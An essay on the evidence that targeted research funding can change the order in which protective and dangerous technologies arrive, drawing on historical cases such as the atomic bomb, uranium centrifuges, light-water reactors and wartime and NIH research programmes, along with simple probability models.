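# Evidence that targeted R&amp;D funding can change the order in which technologies arrive

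## What would count as changing the order in which technologies arrive?

Differential technology development is the policy of advancing technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it. For example, its supporters want broad vaccines before engineered pandemics, and reliable ways of controlling very capable artificial intelligence before the AI itself. A government or funder can speed up the protective technologies, slow down the dangerous ones, or do both.

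The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen (2024) reprints and criticises in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with a weapon that copies itself. People do have some power over the speed of development, and perhaps over its sequence. Bostrom restated this as a formal principle in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which was mainly concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to ordinary innovation policy, writing for research funders, regulators and companies.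 The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the idea but kept its substance.

The practice may be older than its name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of siege defence, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Protective technologies come in three kinds. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. For example, a permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is and reduces the harm, as a seat belt does in a car. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The boundaries are loose, since a seat belt is also part of the car, but each kind must meet a different condition to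 come "first". A safety technology has to fit the design of the thing it makes safe, so its developers often cannot finish until that design exists. A defence has to be in place when the dangerous technology is used. A substitute has to win customers, so an early prototype is not enough.

Nielsen's main objection is that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective. Many analysts thought that the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s, though it looks purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have had less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has immunised only one side. The 2002 paper listed both surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, and Nielsen doubts that many people today would include superintelligence. The objection matters more for choosing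 what to fund next than for studying the past, but anyone who claims that a programme changed the order of arrival still has to name both technologies and explain how one protects against the other.

### Why order can matter even if everything gets built

Some people think such efforts are futile because whatever can be invented eventually will be. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave a careful version of that view, the technological completion conjecture: as long as research does not effectively stop, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Under the conjecture, a neglected capability still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture could be false, because some capability might stay out of reach however long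 people tried, or some feasible technology might never be developed.

The conjecture is about which capabilities humanity ends up with and doesn't specify when they arrive. Bostrom allows that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that the outcome may depend on the order in which they come. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers an easy way to cause great harm, and closing when protection becomes good enough and cheap enough. If the danger comes ten years before the protection, the world is exposed for ten years. If the protection comes first, the world need not be exposed at all, even though it ends up with the same technology.

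Sandberg uses vaccines as a historical example. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long-range ocean voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas. Technologies that arrive early also shape later ones, because they attract investment, set standards and influence the rules that later technologies must meet. Where these effects are strong enough to permanently shut out a rival, order matters even more than the completion conjecture implies.

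Differential development gives society more time, but Bostrom concedes that it is not a solution on its own where protection is far harder to develop than destruction, or where the attacker keeps the advantage even when both technologies are mature.

### Arrival, acceleration and reordering

"Arrival" can mean at least three dates. A technology is demonstrated when someone has made it work once, usable when people other than its inventors can rely on it for its purpose, and widely deployed when most of those who need it have it. Years can separate these stages. According to Sandberg, military resentment held up permissive action links for many years after these locks became mandatory, and units may at one time have set the codes to a string of zeros. Dating this protection from the order to install it would therefore put its arrival much too early.

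Dangerous technologies also develop in stages. A new weapon may at first need rare skills and specialised equipment, and Bostrom suggests that several years could pass before an average person could master it. So the aim is usually to have a defence widely deployed before the people likely to misuse the dangerous technology can use it. The order in which laboratory prototypes appear is weak evidence of whether that will happen.

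Acceleration means that a technology reaches a stated stage earlier than it otherwise would have. Reordering means that it reaches that stage before another technology that would otherwise have come first. Much of the popular evidence that research money is powerful concerns only acceleration. Sandberg thinks that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the moon, each gained at least a decade. He also calls both poor models, because they were products of national-security races and consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Even if the decade is right, it does not establish a reordering until someone names a technology that would otherwise have arrived before the bomb or the moon rocket. Reordering can also happen without any acceleration, if a restriction delays a dangerous technology until after the protection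 against it has arrived on its original date.

### A worked example

Suppose forecasters expect a protection in 8 years and the danger it guards against in 5. Suppose also that the two arrival dates are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 years. The gap between them, the protection's date minus the danger's, then has a mean of 8 − 5 = 3 years and a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 years. The protection comes first when the gap is below zero. Zero is 3 / 2.83 = 1.06 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of that is about 14%.

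Suppose a funder brings the protection forward by 2 years. The mean gap shrinks to 1 year, and the chance that the protection comes first rises to about 36%. Bringing the protection forward by 1 year and delaying the danger by 1 year gives the same figure, because the calculation depends only on the difference between the dates. In the table, "exposure" is the average time the danger exists without the protection, counted as zero when the protection comes first.

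| Combined shift in the two dates | Protection comes first | First by at least a year | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 8% | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 24% | 14% | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 36% | 24% | 1.7 years |
| 3 years | 50% | 36% | 1.1 years |

A two-year shift is a large effect for a research programme, but in this example the danger still comes first nearly two times in three. A 90% chance of the right order would take a combined shift of about 6.6 years, which is longer than the expected wait for the danger. However, the two-year shift cuts average exposure almost in half (last column), so a programme may do a lot of good even if it fails to change the order.

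The result is sensitive to spillover, the effect of research on technologies other than the one it was funded to develop. If the work that brings the protection forward by 2 years also brings the danger forward by 1, the chance that the protection comes first is 24% instead of 36%. If it brings both forward by 2 years, both arrive sooner but the funding doesn't change the chance that the protection comes first. The result also assumes that the two arrival dates are independent, which is optimistic where both technologies draw on the same science. With a correlation of 0.5 between the dates, the protection starts with a 7% chance of coming first, and a 2-year shift raises this to 31%.

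Delaying a dangerous technology by a year may change the gap between it and a protective one as much as accelerating the protective one by a year, but delay is harder to achieve. Nearly every developer has to hold back, since one who continues can undo the delay. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, as Sandberg observes, so it can go ahead even if other funders wrongly doubt it. This is a reason to consider acceleration seriously, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will be large enough to change which technology arrives first.

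### When the protection has to wait for the danger

Some protections can't be developed until the danger exists, for example because developers need a sample of the pathogen or a working copy of the system they want to make safe. *P* then equals *D* plus a development time, say 3 years, so the protection can't come first however much anyone spends. Delaying the danger by a year also delays the protection by a year, and the gap between them stays the same.

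Money can still shorten the development time. If 2 of the 3 years go on general work, such as building test facilities or manufacturing capacity, and a funder pays for that work beforehand, the gap falls to 1 year. Delaying the danger then becomes useful again, provided that someone prepares during the delay. Where protection cannot come first, Bostrom recommends minimising the gap so that other countermeasures, or luck, can cover it. If the danger takes 4 years to get from its first demonstration to general use, a protection that takes 3 years from that demonstration still arrives in time to prevent most of the harm. The working paper *Differential technology development* (2022) likewise argued that the approach can remain useful late in a harmful technology's spread.

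Because preparation depends on the danger, there is also an argument for starting the dangerous research sooner. The university seminar notes *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstruct it from the 2014 book. The argument is that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that begins early has weaker tools and so takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation. This assumes that people will not prepare based on a forecast, which is not true everywhere. Cryptographers are already developing codes to resist quantum computers that do not yet exist at the necessary scale. An early start may also make the danger arrive sooner, so people would have to finish preparing by an earlier date even though they had more time in total.

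The value of protective work also depends on when it is done. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that some work on reducing existential risk, including setting the field's course and helping it grow, is most valuable early, while other work is more valuable later. Funding detailed engineering against a danger that nobody can yet describe may achieve little.

### The four tests

A claim that funding changed the order of arrival bundles together several claims that need separate evidence.

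1. Did effort move to the target?
2. Did the target arrive sooner than it would have otherwise?
3. Did it overtake a named technology?
4. Did the lead last until the protection was used?

Budgets, staff numbers and publications bear on the test of effort. They are the easiest evidence to collect but the least conclusive, because researchers can relabel existing work, or a field may be waiting for an instrument whose development grants can't speed up. Sandberg expects funding to shift arrival dates most in understudied fields, because early work yields the most knowledge there, and in fields where developers can improve an existing technical core.

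An intervention can pass the date test and still fail the order test, as the table shows. Even if a protection arrives a month before the danger, it fails the last test if it then stays in a laboratory for five years. The history of the permissive action link suggests that such failures can have more to do with the users than with the science. For a restriction such as an export control, the date test is whether the danger arrived later than it would have otherwise.

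Every test after the one on effort depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the funding or restriction. Bostrom imagines a "re-run" of human history in which the Industrial Revolution happens at another time and place, or never, but no one can carry out such a re-run. Historians instead compare what happened with the progress of rival teams working on the same problem without the money, with similar fields that the funder passed over, or with forecasts written before the programme began. Rival teams are often informative, because independent inventors sometimes reach the same technology at nearly the same time.

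A single case is weak evidence even when its dates are beyond dispute, because either technology could plausibly arrive first whether or not the programme worked. In the worked example, an observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the programme gained 2 years or gained nothing. Seeing the protection arrive first should raise the observer's confidence that the programme worked from 50% to about 71%, while seeing the danger arrive first should lower it only to about 43%.

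Funders back what already looks promising, which makes it harder to tell whether their money changed when a technology arrived. Suppose one protective technology is due in 4 years and another in 8, and a funder sensibly picks the nearer one but has no effect on when it arrives. Someone who later compares the two will credit the funder with 4 years of acceleration.

The cases people remember are also a biased sample. If a hundred programmes faced the odds in the worked example and none of them changed an arrival date, the protection would still come first in about fourteen. Those fourteen are the ones people are likely to write books about and commemorate, and a list drawn from them would make every programme look successful even though none had changed the order.

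## Is the order of inventions fixed in advance?

Funders can change the order in which technologies arrive only if that order isn't already settled, and there is a serious case that it is. On this view, an invention appears soon after the discoveries, materials and tools it depends on. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) gives the telephone as an example. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office in 1876 only hours ahead of Elisha Gray, so the world would probably have had a telephone at about the same time without Bell. If most inventions are like this, a funder who backs one technology ahead of another is paying for something that either was about to happen anyway or cannot work yet.

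### How common is simultaneous invention?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 such cases by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of researchers have turned to the problem. Funders can do little about accumulated knowledge at short notice, but they can change how many researchers work on a problem.

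Some versions of the claim are stronger. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that only discoveries made once need a special explanation. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, holds that almost every significant new technology is invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions are often accidents.

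A list of simultaneous inventions can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Potter instead looked for parallel work on each of about 190 major inventions from a general list covering 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close. These rates are high, but well short of "almost all". Some of the parallel work also could not have replaced the original. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

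Rates of independent discovery are far lower for ordinary research. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several attempts to measure them and settled on roughly 2–3% for scientific papers. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest only about 0.02% for patents. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it would be 12%.

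Importance probably explains much of the difference. Researchers crowd into problems that look valuable. In structural biology, for example, more teams work on the proteins whose structures promise the most citations. Clancy concludes that the major lines of knowledge are robust but the minor ones are not, and that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter is less worried about those ideas, because the list of major inventions includes some that nobody recognised as important at the time, yet its overall rate of duplication is still high. Potter calls this weak evidence.

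### The nuclear chain reaction

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split further atoms, so the reaction grows exponentially. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Leo Szilard thought of the idea in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military potential, and that Lev Landau thought of it independently in the Soviet Union in 1934. As far as anyone knows, nobody else did for the next four years.

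In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Within about a week of the news becoming public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently realized that a chain reaction might be possible. Only two people had had the idea in the previous six years, so the rate of discovery had risen several hundredfold. Szilard had planned to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about it, but was ill with a bad cold. Joliot-Curie's team decided to publish, and by late April the idea was in *Nature* and the *New York Times*. Once fission was known, the absence of any one of these physicists would have delayed the idea by days.

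Fission itself fits the theory less well. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934, but believed they were making new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested in the same year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof, and her paper had little influence. So physicists had the evidence for four years before anyone understood it. If they had understood it in 1934, governments could have worked on a bomb for several years before the Second World War began.

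The discovery of fission came close to fixing when scientists would think of a bomb, but it left the date of the weapon itself more open. A uranium bomb has to use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split. The American programme overlooked this for two years, until British scientists pointed it out, and Ord thinks the German programme probably never considered a fast-neutron bomb. All five of the war's major powers tried to build a bomb, but only the United States, which spent by far the most, finished one before the war ended.

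### Inventions that were possible but late

Wars have sometimes split one scientific community into two, so historians can check whether the separated halves kept studying the same things. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists off from journals published on the other side. The titles of their papers suggest that the two sides' subjects grew further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also went separate ways during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague revealed that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems. If knowledge and tools alone determined what came next, the two sides should have stayed closer together.

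Some inventions also appear years after they become feasible. Sandberg calls these "sleeping beauties" and gives the example of semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. Other early ideas are not yet feasible. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg realised that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine that was powerful for its weight, but no such engine existed.

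The uranium centrifuge is a better-documented case. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and the rest is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving gas richer in uranium-235 near the middle. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), the United States led in centrifuge design in the 1930s but abandoned the method midway through the Manhattan Project.

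The decision was reasonable given what the managers knew. A history published by the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) describes plans for a small plant of 6,000 centrifuges that would make 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. By autumn 1942 the experimental machine achieved only 60% of the predicted separation, so the plant might have needed 25,000 centrifuges instead. The full-scale model vibrated violently at certain speeds, and engineers could not make a gas-tight, corrosion-resistant seal.

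After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built working centrifuges, which became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. According to Ord, the improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The rotor now stood on a needle, in a loose bearing with damping, and an electromagnetic drive spun it. During the war, the American and Soviet teams had both settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it, so having several teams on a problem helps less when they all try the same thing.

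The United States was also slow to return to the idea. Kemp reports that American officials decided centrifuges were no real alternative to their existing gaseous-diffusion plants, which push uranium gas through porous barriers, and that American spies learned of important Soviet progress five years later. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) describes the centrifuge as the main proliferation concern of the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and governments now restrict its export. Cheap enrichment therefore arrived after the bomb, though it might have arrived alongside it. No one intended this delay. The centrifuge needed a fresh approach rather than a new discovery, although no one can be sure that a wartime team with a better design would have finished in time.

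### How submarines shaped the nuclear power industry

Path dependence means that early events influence which technologies succeed later, even when the original reasons no longer apply. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) applied this idea to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. Light water dominates the power reactor market, although Cowan says many consider it inferior to its rivals. Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors had looked likely to win in the early years of civilian nuclear power.

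In Cowan's account, the US Navy adopted light water early and paid to develop it heavily for submarines. When a market for civilian reactors opened, light water had a long head start. Each reactor built gave manufacturers and operators experience, which made the next one cheaper and less risky to order, an effect economists call dynamic increasing returns. By the time rival designs were ready to compete, light water was entrenched.

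The light water reactor is one of the stronger cases for the view that funding can change the order in which technologies arrive. Funding moved effort towards this design, which overtook a specific rival in wide deployment and kept its lead for decades. However, the rivals never received comparable development, so their supposed superiority is partly guesswork, and light water might have won anyway. The Navy also wanted submarines, not control of the civilian market, so the case is better evidence that funding has lasting effects than that funders can choose those effects.

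Clancy discusses cases like this more generally in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. Path dependence could be strong because existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, researchers explore only some of them, and whatever gets an early lead tends to attract more investment. On the other side, the useful combinations may be few, different routes can lead to the same laws of nature, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. Clancy thinks policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will tend to turn up eventually. This view is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture.

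### One inventor fewer, or half the field

Simultaneous invention shows that the world could often have done without a particular inventor, but it doesn't show that the world could have done without half the people working on the problem. Suppose that a technology's prerequisites are in place and that each team working on it independently has about a 5% chance of success each year. The average wait for the first success is then 1 / (0.05 × the number of teams) years.

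| Teams | Average wait | Delay if one team drops out | Delay if half drop out | Chance that a second team succeeds within a year of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 year | 19 days | 1 year | 61% |
| 10 | 2 years | 2.7 months | 2 years | 36% |
| 4 | 5 years | 1.7 years | 5 years | 14% |
| 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 5% |

With 20 teams, simultaneous invention is common and losing one team hardly matters, but losing half of them doubles the wait. Doubling the number of teams halves the wait, which saves six months in a field of 20 and two and a half years in a field of 4. The model may overstate the benefit of funding, because new teams may be less able than the existing ones or may copy their mistakes, as the centrifuge teams' shared error suggests. While a prerequisite is missing, no team can succeed, however many there are.

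Writing about the theory of simultaneous discovery, Merton pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others were trying, so they can't tell how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by awarding only one grant per problem. If they cut the number of researchers far enough, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

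### When the order is loose

Funding cannot make a technology arrive before something it depends on. A telescope needs clear glass, and an electric telegraph needs electricity. The order can vary most when two technologies have separate prerequisites, and Sandberg thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently enough for their order to be highly contingent. For instance, space rockets might have come before nuclear weapons.

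The number of teams working on a technology also matters, because it affects how long the technology takes to arrive once it is feasible. Suppose the prerequisites for a dangerous technology are complete five years before those for the technology that protects against it. If each technology takes 10 years on average to arrive after its prerequisites are complete, with a constant chance of success each year, the protection comes first about 30% of the time. Doubling the effort on the protection raises this to about 40%. If both fields are so crowded that each technology takes only one year on average, the protection has less than a 1% chance of coming first, even if the effort on it is doubled. In that case a funder would do better to pay for the protection's missing prerequisites.

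High cost tends to keep the number of teams small. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer could each think of a chain reaction without funding, but very few organisations could pay for an enrichment plant or a new type of reactor, so a few officials decided which designs went ahead. High cost also limits who can change the order of inventions when it isn't fixed. The US Navy could afford to develop a reactor, but a private foundation might be unable to afford the technologies whose order is easiest to change.

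## Does targeted money change what researchers work on?

The first of the four tests is whether a funder who can afford to back a technology can also get people to work on it. A bigger budget doesn't guarantee this, because other funders may leave a topic once someone else is paying for it, or the money may go into higher salaries for the people already there. Funders tend to back promising fields, so the most informative studies examine cases where money reached one field rather than another for reasons that had little to do with its promise.

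### How far scientists will move for a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues "requests for applications", which set money aside for topics its staff have chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how readily scientists change what they work on in return for funding.

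For each scientist and each call, Myers scored how closely the call's text resembled the scientist's earlier papers. The score is high when both often use the same rare terms. Across about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, the average chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. Myers then compared how similarity and the amount of money offered affected that chance, controlling for fixed differences between scientists, the year, and the NIH institute that issued the call.

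Similarity had a much larger effect on applications than funding did. In most versions of Myers's model, a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity increased the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in funding. The closest matches account for much of this difference. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

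Getting scientists to change direction even slightly was expensive. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an easy next step. A funder would have to offer about four times as much money to make work on a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, still in monkeys, equally attractive. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the difference as $1 million a year.

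The estimate is less certain because NIH staff do not choose topics at random. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying, and some of those diseases would attract scientists anyway. Staff also told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in the NIH's portfolio, which are probably topics scientists like less. If scientists avoid a topic for reasons other than its distance from their own work, some of the extra money compensates them for that, and the estimate overstates the price of changing direction. The calls are also less targeted than the name suggests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on the virus, but the NIH call that covered a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and bacteria.

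Targeted research may still be good value, because more productive scientists seem to apply for targeted grants, and Myers thinks this may more than offset the extra cost. With the fullest set of controls, targeted and ordinary grants had the same effect, about 7%, on the average impact factor of the journals in which the winners published.

These results suggest that a targeted call works mainly by recruiting people who are already close to the topic, so it costs more when a protective technology has few neighbouring specialists. Researchers may also change topic only briefly. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), which summarises the earlier draft, reported that many returned to their previous interests when the award ended. However, Myers studied people who already had publications to compare with the call. A funder might pay less to attract students who have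 not yet specialised.

### Half the patents were for other diseases

Research funded for one disease may still produce results that matter more for another. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) traced where the results of NIH grants were used. They used a quirk in the agency's rules to separate the effect of the money from how promising the field already was.

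Committees organised by scientific topic score the applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a group of diseases, then has to fund its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are probably about as good as those just below it, so luck largely decides which research areas win more of these close calls. Suppose an area has five applications close to the cut-off, each for $2 million. On average it should win half of them, or $5 million. If three succeed, it gets $6 million, a windfall of $1 million. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that received larger and smaller windfalls.

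One study of NIH funding linked grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. Those links alone would not show that the grants had added anything, because companies might have paid for the same research themselves. So the study also counted company patents that cited similar papers, whoever had funded the work. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents in this wider group, or roughly one for every two or three grants.

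About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the funding targeted. A patent on heart stents, for example, might cite research paid for with diabetes money. If the same split applies to the 2.7 patents, $10 million buys about 1.35 patents for the intended disease, at roughly $7.4 million each.

The other half is a bonus for a funder who wants better medicine in general, but a funder who wants one technology to arrive before another needs to know whether that half is spread thinly over many fields or goes mainly to the rival technology. The same worry arises with AI safety research.

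Azoulay and colleagues left out the targeted calls that Myers studied, because special committees judge them. Their estimate is therefore for extra money that reached a field partly by luck, and money aimed at a specific goal may spill over less. The patent data are also imperfect. Ouellette (2018) points out in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* that patents may cite papers that had no real influence, and that firms may build on research they don't cite.

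### American research in the Second World War

These studies concern small changes within a stable system. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) examines a much larger change. Before World War II, the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed 2,254 contracts, worth over $9 billion in today's money, with 461 firms, universities and other contractors. The work ranged from radar to mass-produced penicillin, one of the war's best-known accelerated projects. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

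Researchers certainly changed what they worked on during the Second World War. By autumn 1941, before the United States entered the war, research for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Many of them were working on problems far from their previous research. Academic physicists led most of the major programmes because few Americans had direct experience of the problems. But the war gave scientists a strong reason to help, and OSRD was shorter of talent than of money. A peacetime funder with the same budget might attract far fewer people.

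To find out what remained after the war, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They measured each cluster's exposure by the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded. Before the war, patenting followed parallel trends in the more and less exposed clusters. By 1970 the most exposed were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT housed the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war and then fell back close to their old level, but by 1965 they were more than ten times as numerous as before the war.

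A cluster can grow because inventors move there from other clusters, so this comparison can't show that the country as a whole invented more. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared US patenting with foreign patenting in fields where OSRD was more and less active. In the quarter of fields with the most OSRD funding, US patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. American invention had shifted towards electronics and communications.

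Comparing fields as well as countries controls for anything that held foreign inventors back in general, such as war damage. It does not control for post-war influences that favoured the same fields only in the United States, which may include Cold War demand for electronics. OSRD also chose its subjects deliberately, but Gross and Sampat argue that it chose them for their immediate military use rather than their long-term commercial promise. The parallel trends before the war support this, although a field's earlier patents might not have revealed that it was close to a breakthrough.

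### Why a temporary push can last

OSRD closed after the war, yet the gap in patenting between the clusters was still growing in 1970. Gross and Sampat attribute the growth to other companies that moved into the clusters or started there, and to inventors benefiting increasingly from work nearby. They found that the firms and inventors who had worked for OSRD did not account for it, and that later federal spending helped but was not necessary.

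The economist Daron Acemoglu developed a more general theory, called directed technical change. Companies direct their research to where they expect the most profit, and research is often easier where it can build on earlier results. If a government supports a field for a few years, researchers there have more results to build on, so further research becomes more profitable. Companies may then continue without government support, much as they did with the light-water reactor after the US Navy developed it. If the support is too small to change which field is most profitable, researchers have little reason to stay when it ends. This might explain why wartime funding had lasting effects while many of the scientists in Myers's study went back to their old subjects.

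### The space race

The race to the moon also drew many people into space work. The US space agency, NASA, did most of its work through contractors, whose workforce on NASA projects grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. By 1988 NASA and its contractors together employed only about 52,000 people.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) examines how this spending affected American manufacturing. NASA hired firms that already had useful technology, and those firms might have grown anyway. So Kantor and Whalley took a list of space technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme and searched for them in US patents from before 1958. This identified the industries in each county that had relevant expertise before the space race, without relying on NASA's choice of contractors. They compared these industries with others before and after the race began, using data from 1947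 to 1992.

Companies with NASA contracts often increased employment and capital investment by 35% to 50%, according to Florida State University, where Kantor works. But other industries in the same county and neighbouring regions showed little sign of benefiting. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley conclude that the programme had only modest economic effects, even within space-related industries. They studied manufacturing contractors, so they could have missed benefits from NASA's own laboratories, from university research or in other parts of the economy.

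These results don't conflict with the wartime ones, since manufacturing output and patents measure different things. They also don't show how much sooner the moon landing happened because of the money. Kantor argues that people should judge such programmes mainly by whether they achieve their mission. A funder who wants to change the order in which two technologies arrive might prefer a programme with few spillovers.

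### When scientists are scarce

Spending can rise much faster than the number of researchers. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. So when the government spends more, much of the money raises the wages of scientists who were already employed.

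Goolsbee found in US survey data on pay that federal research spending raised wages significantly, particularly for scientists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy might be 30% to 50% too high. Private companies also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research of their own.

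The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers for each 1% increase in pay. *Defensive Hiring*, a more recent economics paper, estimates it at 0.17 for 1970–1995 and 0.07 for 1996–2019. Suppose spending on researchers' salaries in a field doubles. With an elasticity of 0.17, the number of researchers rises by about 11% and their pay by 81%, while with an elasticity of 0.07, the number rises by about 5% and pay by 91%.

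The number of researchers that funding adds could make a large difference to arrival dates. In the simple model of independent teams, doubling the number of teams would cut a 10-year wait to 5 years. If doubling the budget adds only 11% more researchers, and the number of teams grows by the same percentage, the wait falls to about 9 years.

Azoulay and colleagues found no measurable crowding out of private research. This does not necessarily contradict Goolsbee, because the windfalls they studied were probably too small to affect biologists' pay in general. Their method compares research areas with one another, so it would miss a rise in wages that affected all of them equally. Their result is a better guide to the effects of a modest grant programme than to those of doubling the whole budget.

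The main reply to Goolsbee is that the supply of researchers grows over time. Higher pay attracts students, who join the field after training, and a government can pay for that training directly. Romer (2001) framed the policy choice this way in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* The reply is much stronger for a technology that is fifteen years away than for one that people need in four, because a new doctoral student may take five years or more to qualify. The falling elasticity in *Defensive Hiring* is another reason not to expect a quick response, although a larger one may build up over decades.

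A field can grow faster than the total supply of scientists by recruiting from neighbouring fields, though Myers's results suggest that this is expensive. The neighbouring fields lose researchers, which may be harmful, but if those researchers were working on the dangerous technology, their move helps to change the order in which the technologies arrive. A funder who hires them to work on the protective technology both speeds it up and slows the dangerous one, provided that other people don't quickly take the vacant jobs.

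### Why more patents do not mean an earlier arrival

A patent count measures how many inventions people registered, not when a technology first worked. Patents vary enormously in value, and a field can gain hundreds of them without solving the one problem delaying the technology, as when wartime engineers kept adjusting a centrifuge design that needed a new approach.

Patenting can also increase because a technology has already arrived, as companies find new uses for it and patent the improvements. Much of the growth in Middlesex County came in the 1950s and 1960s, after radar had already been used in the war. That growth is good evidence that the funding changed what American inventors did next, but weak evidence about when radar would otherwise have become usable.

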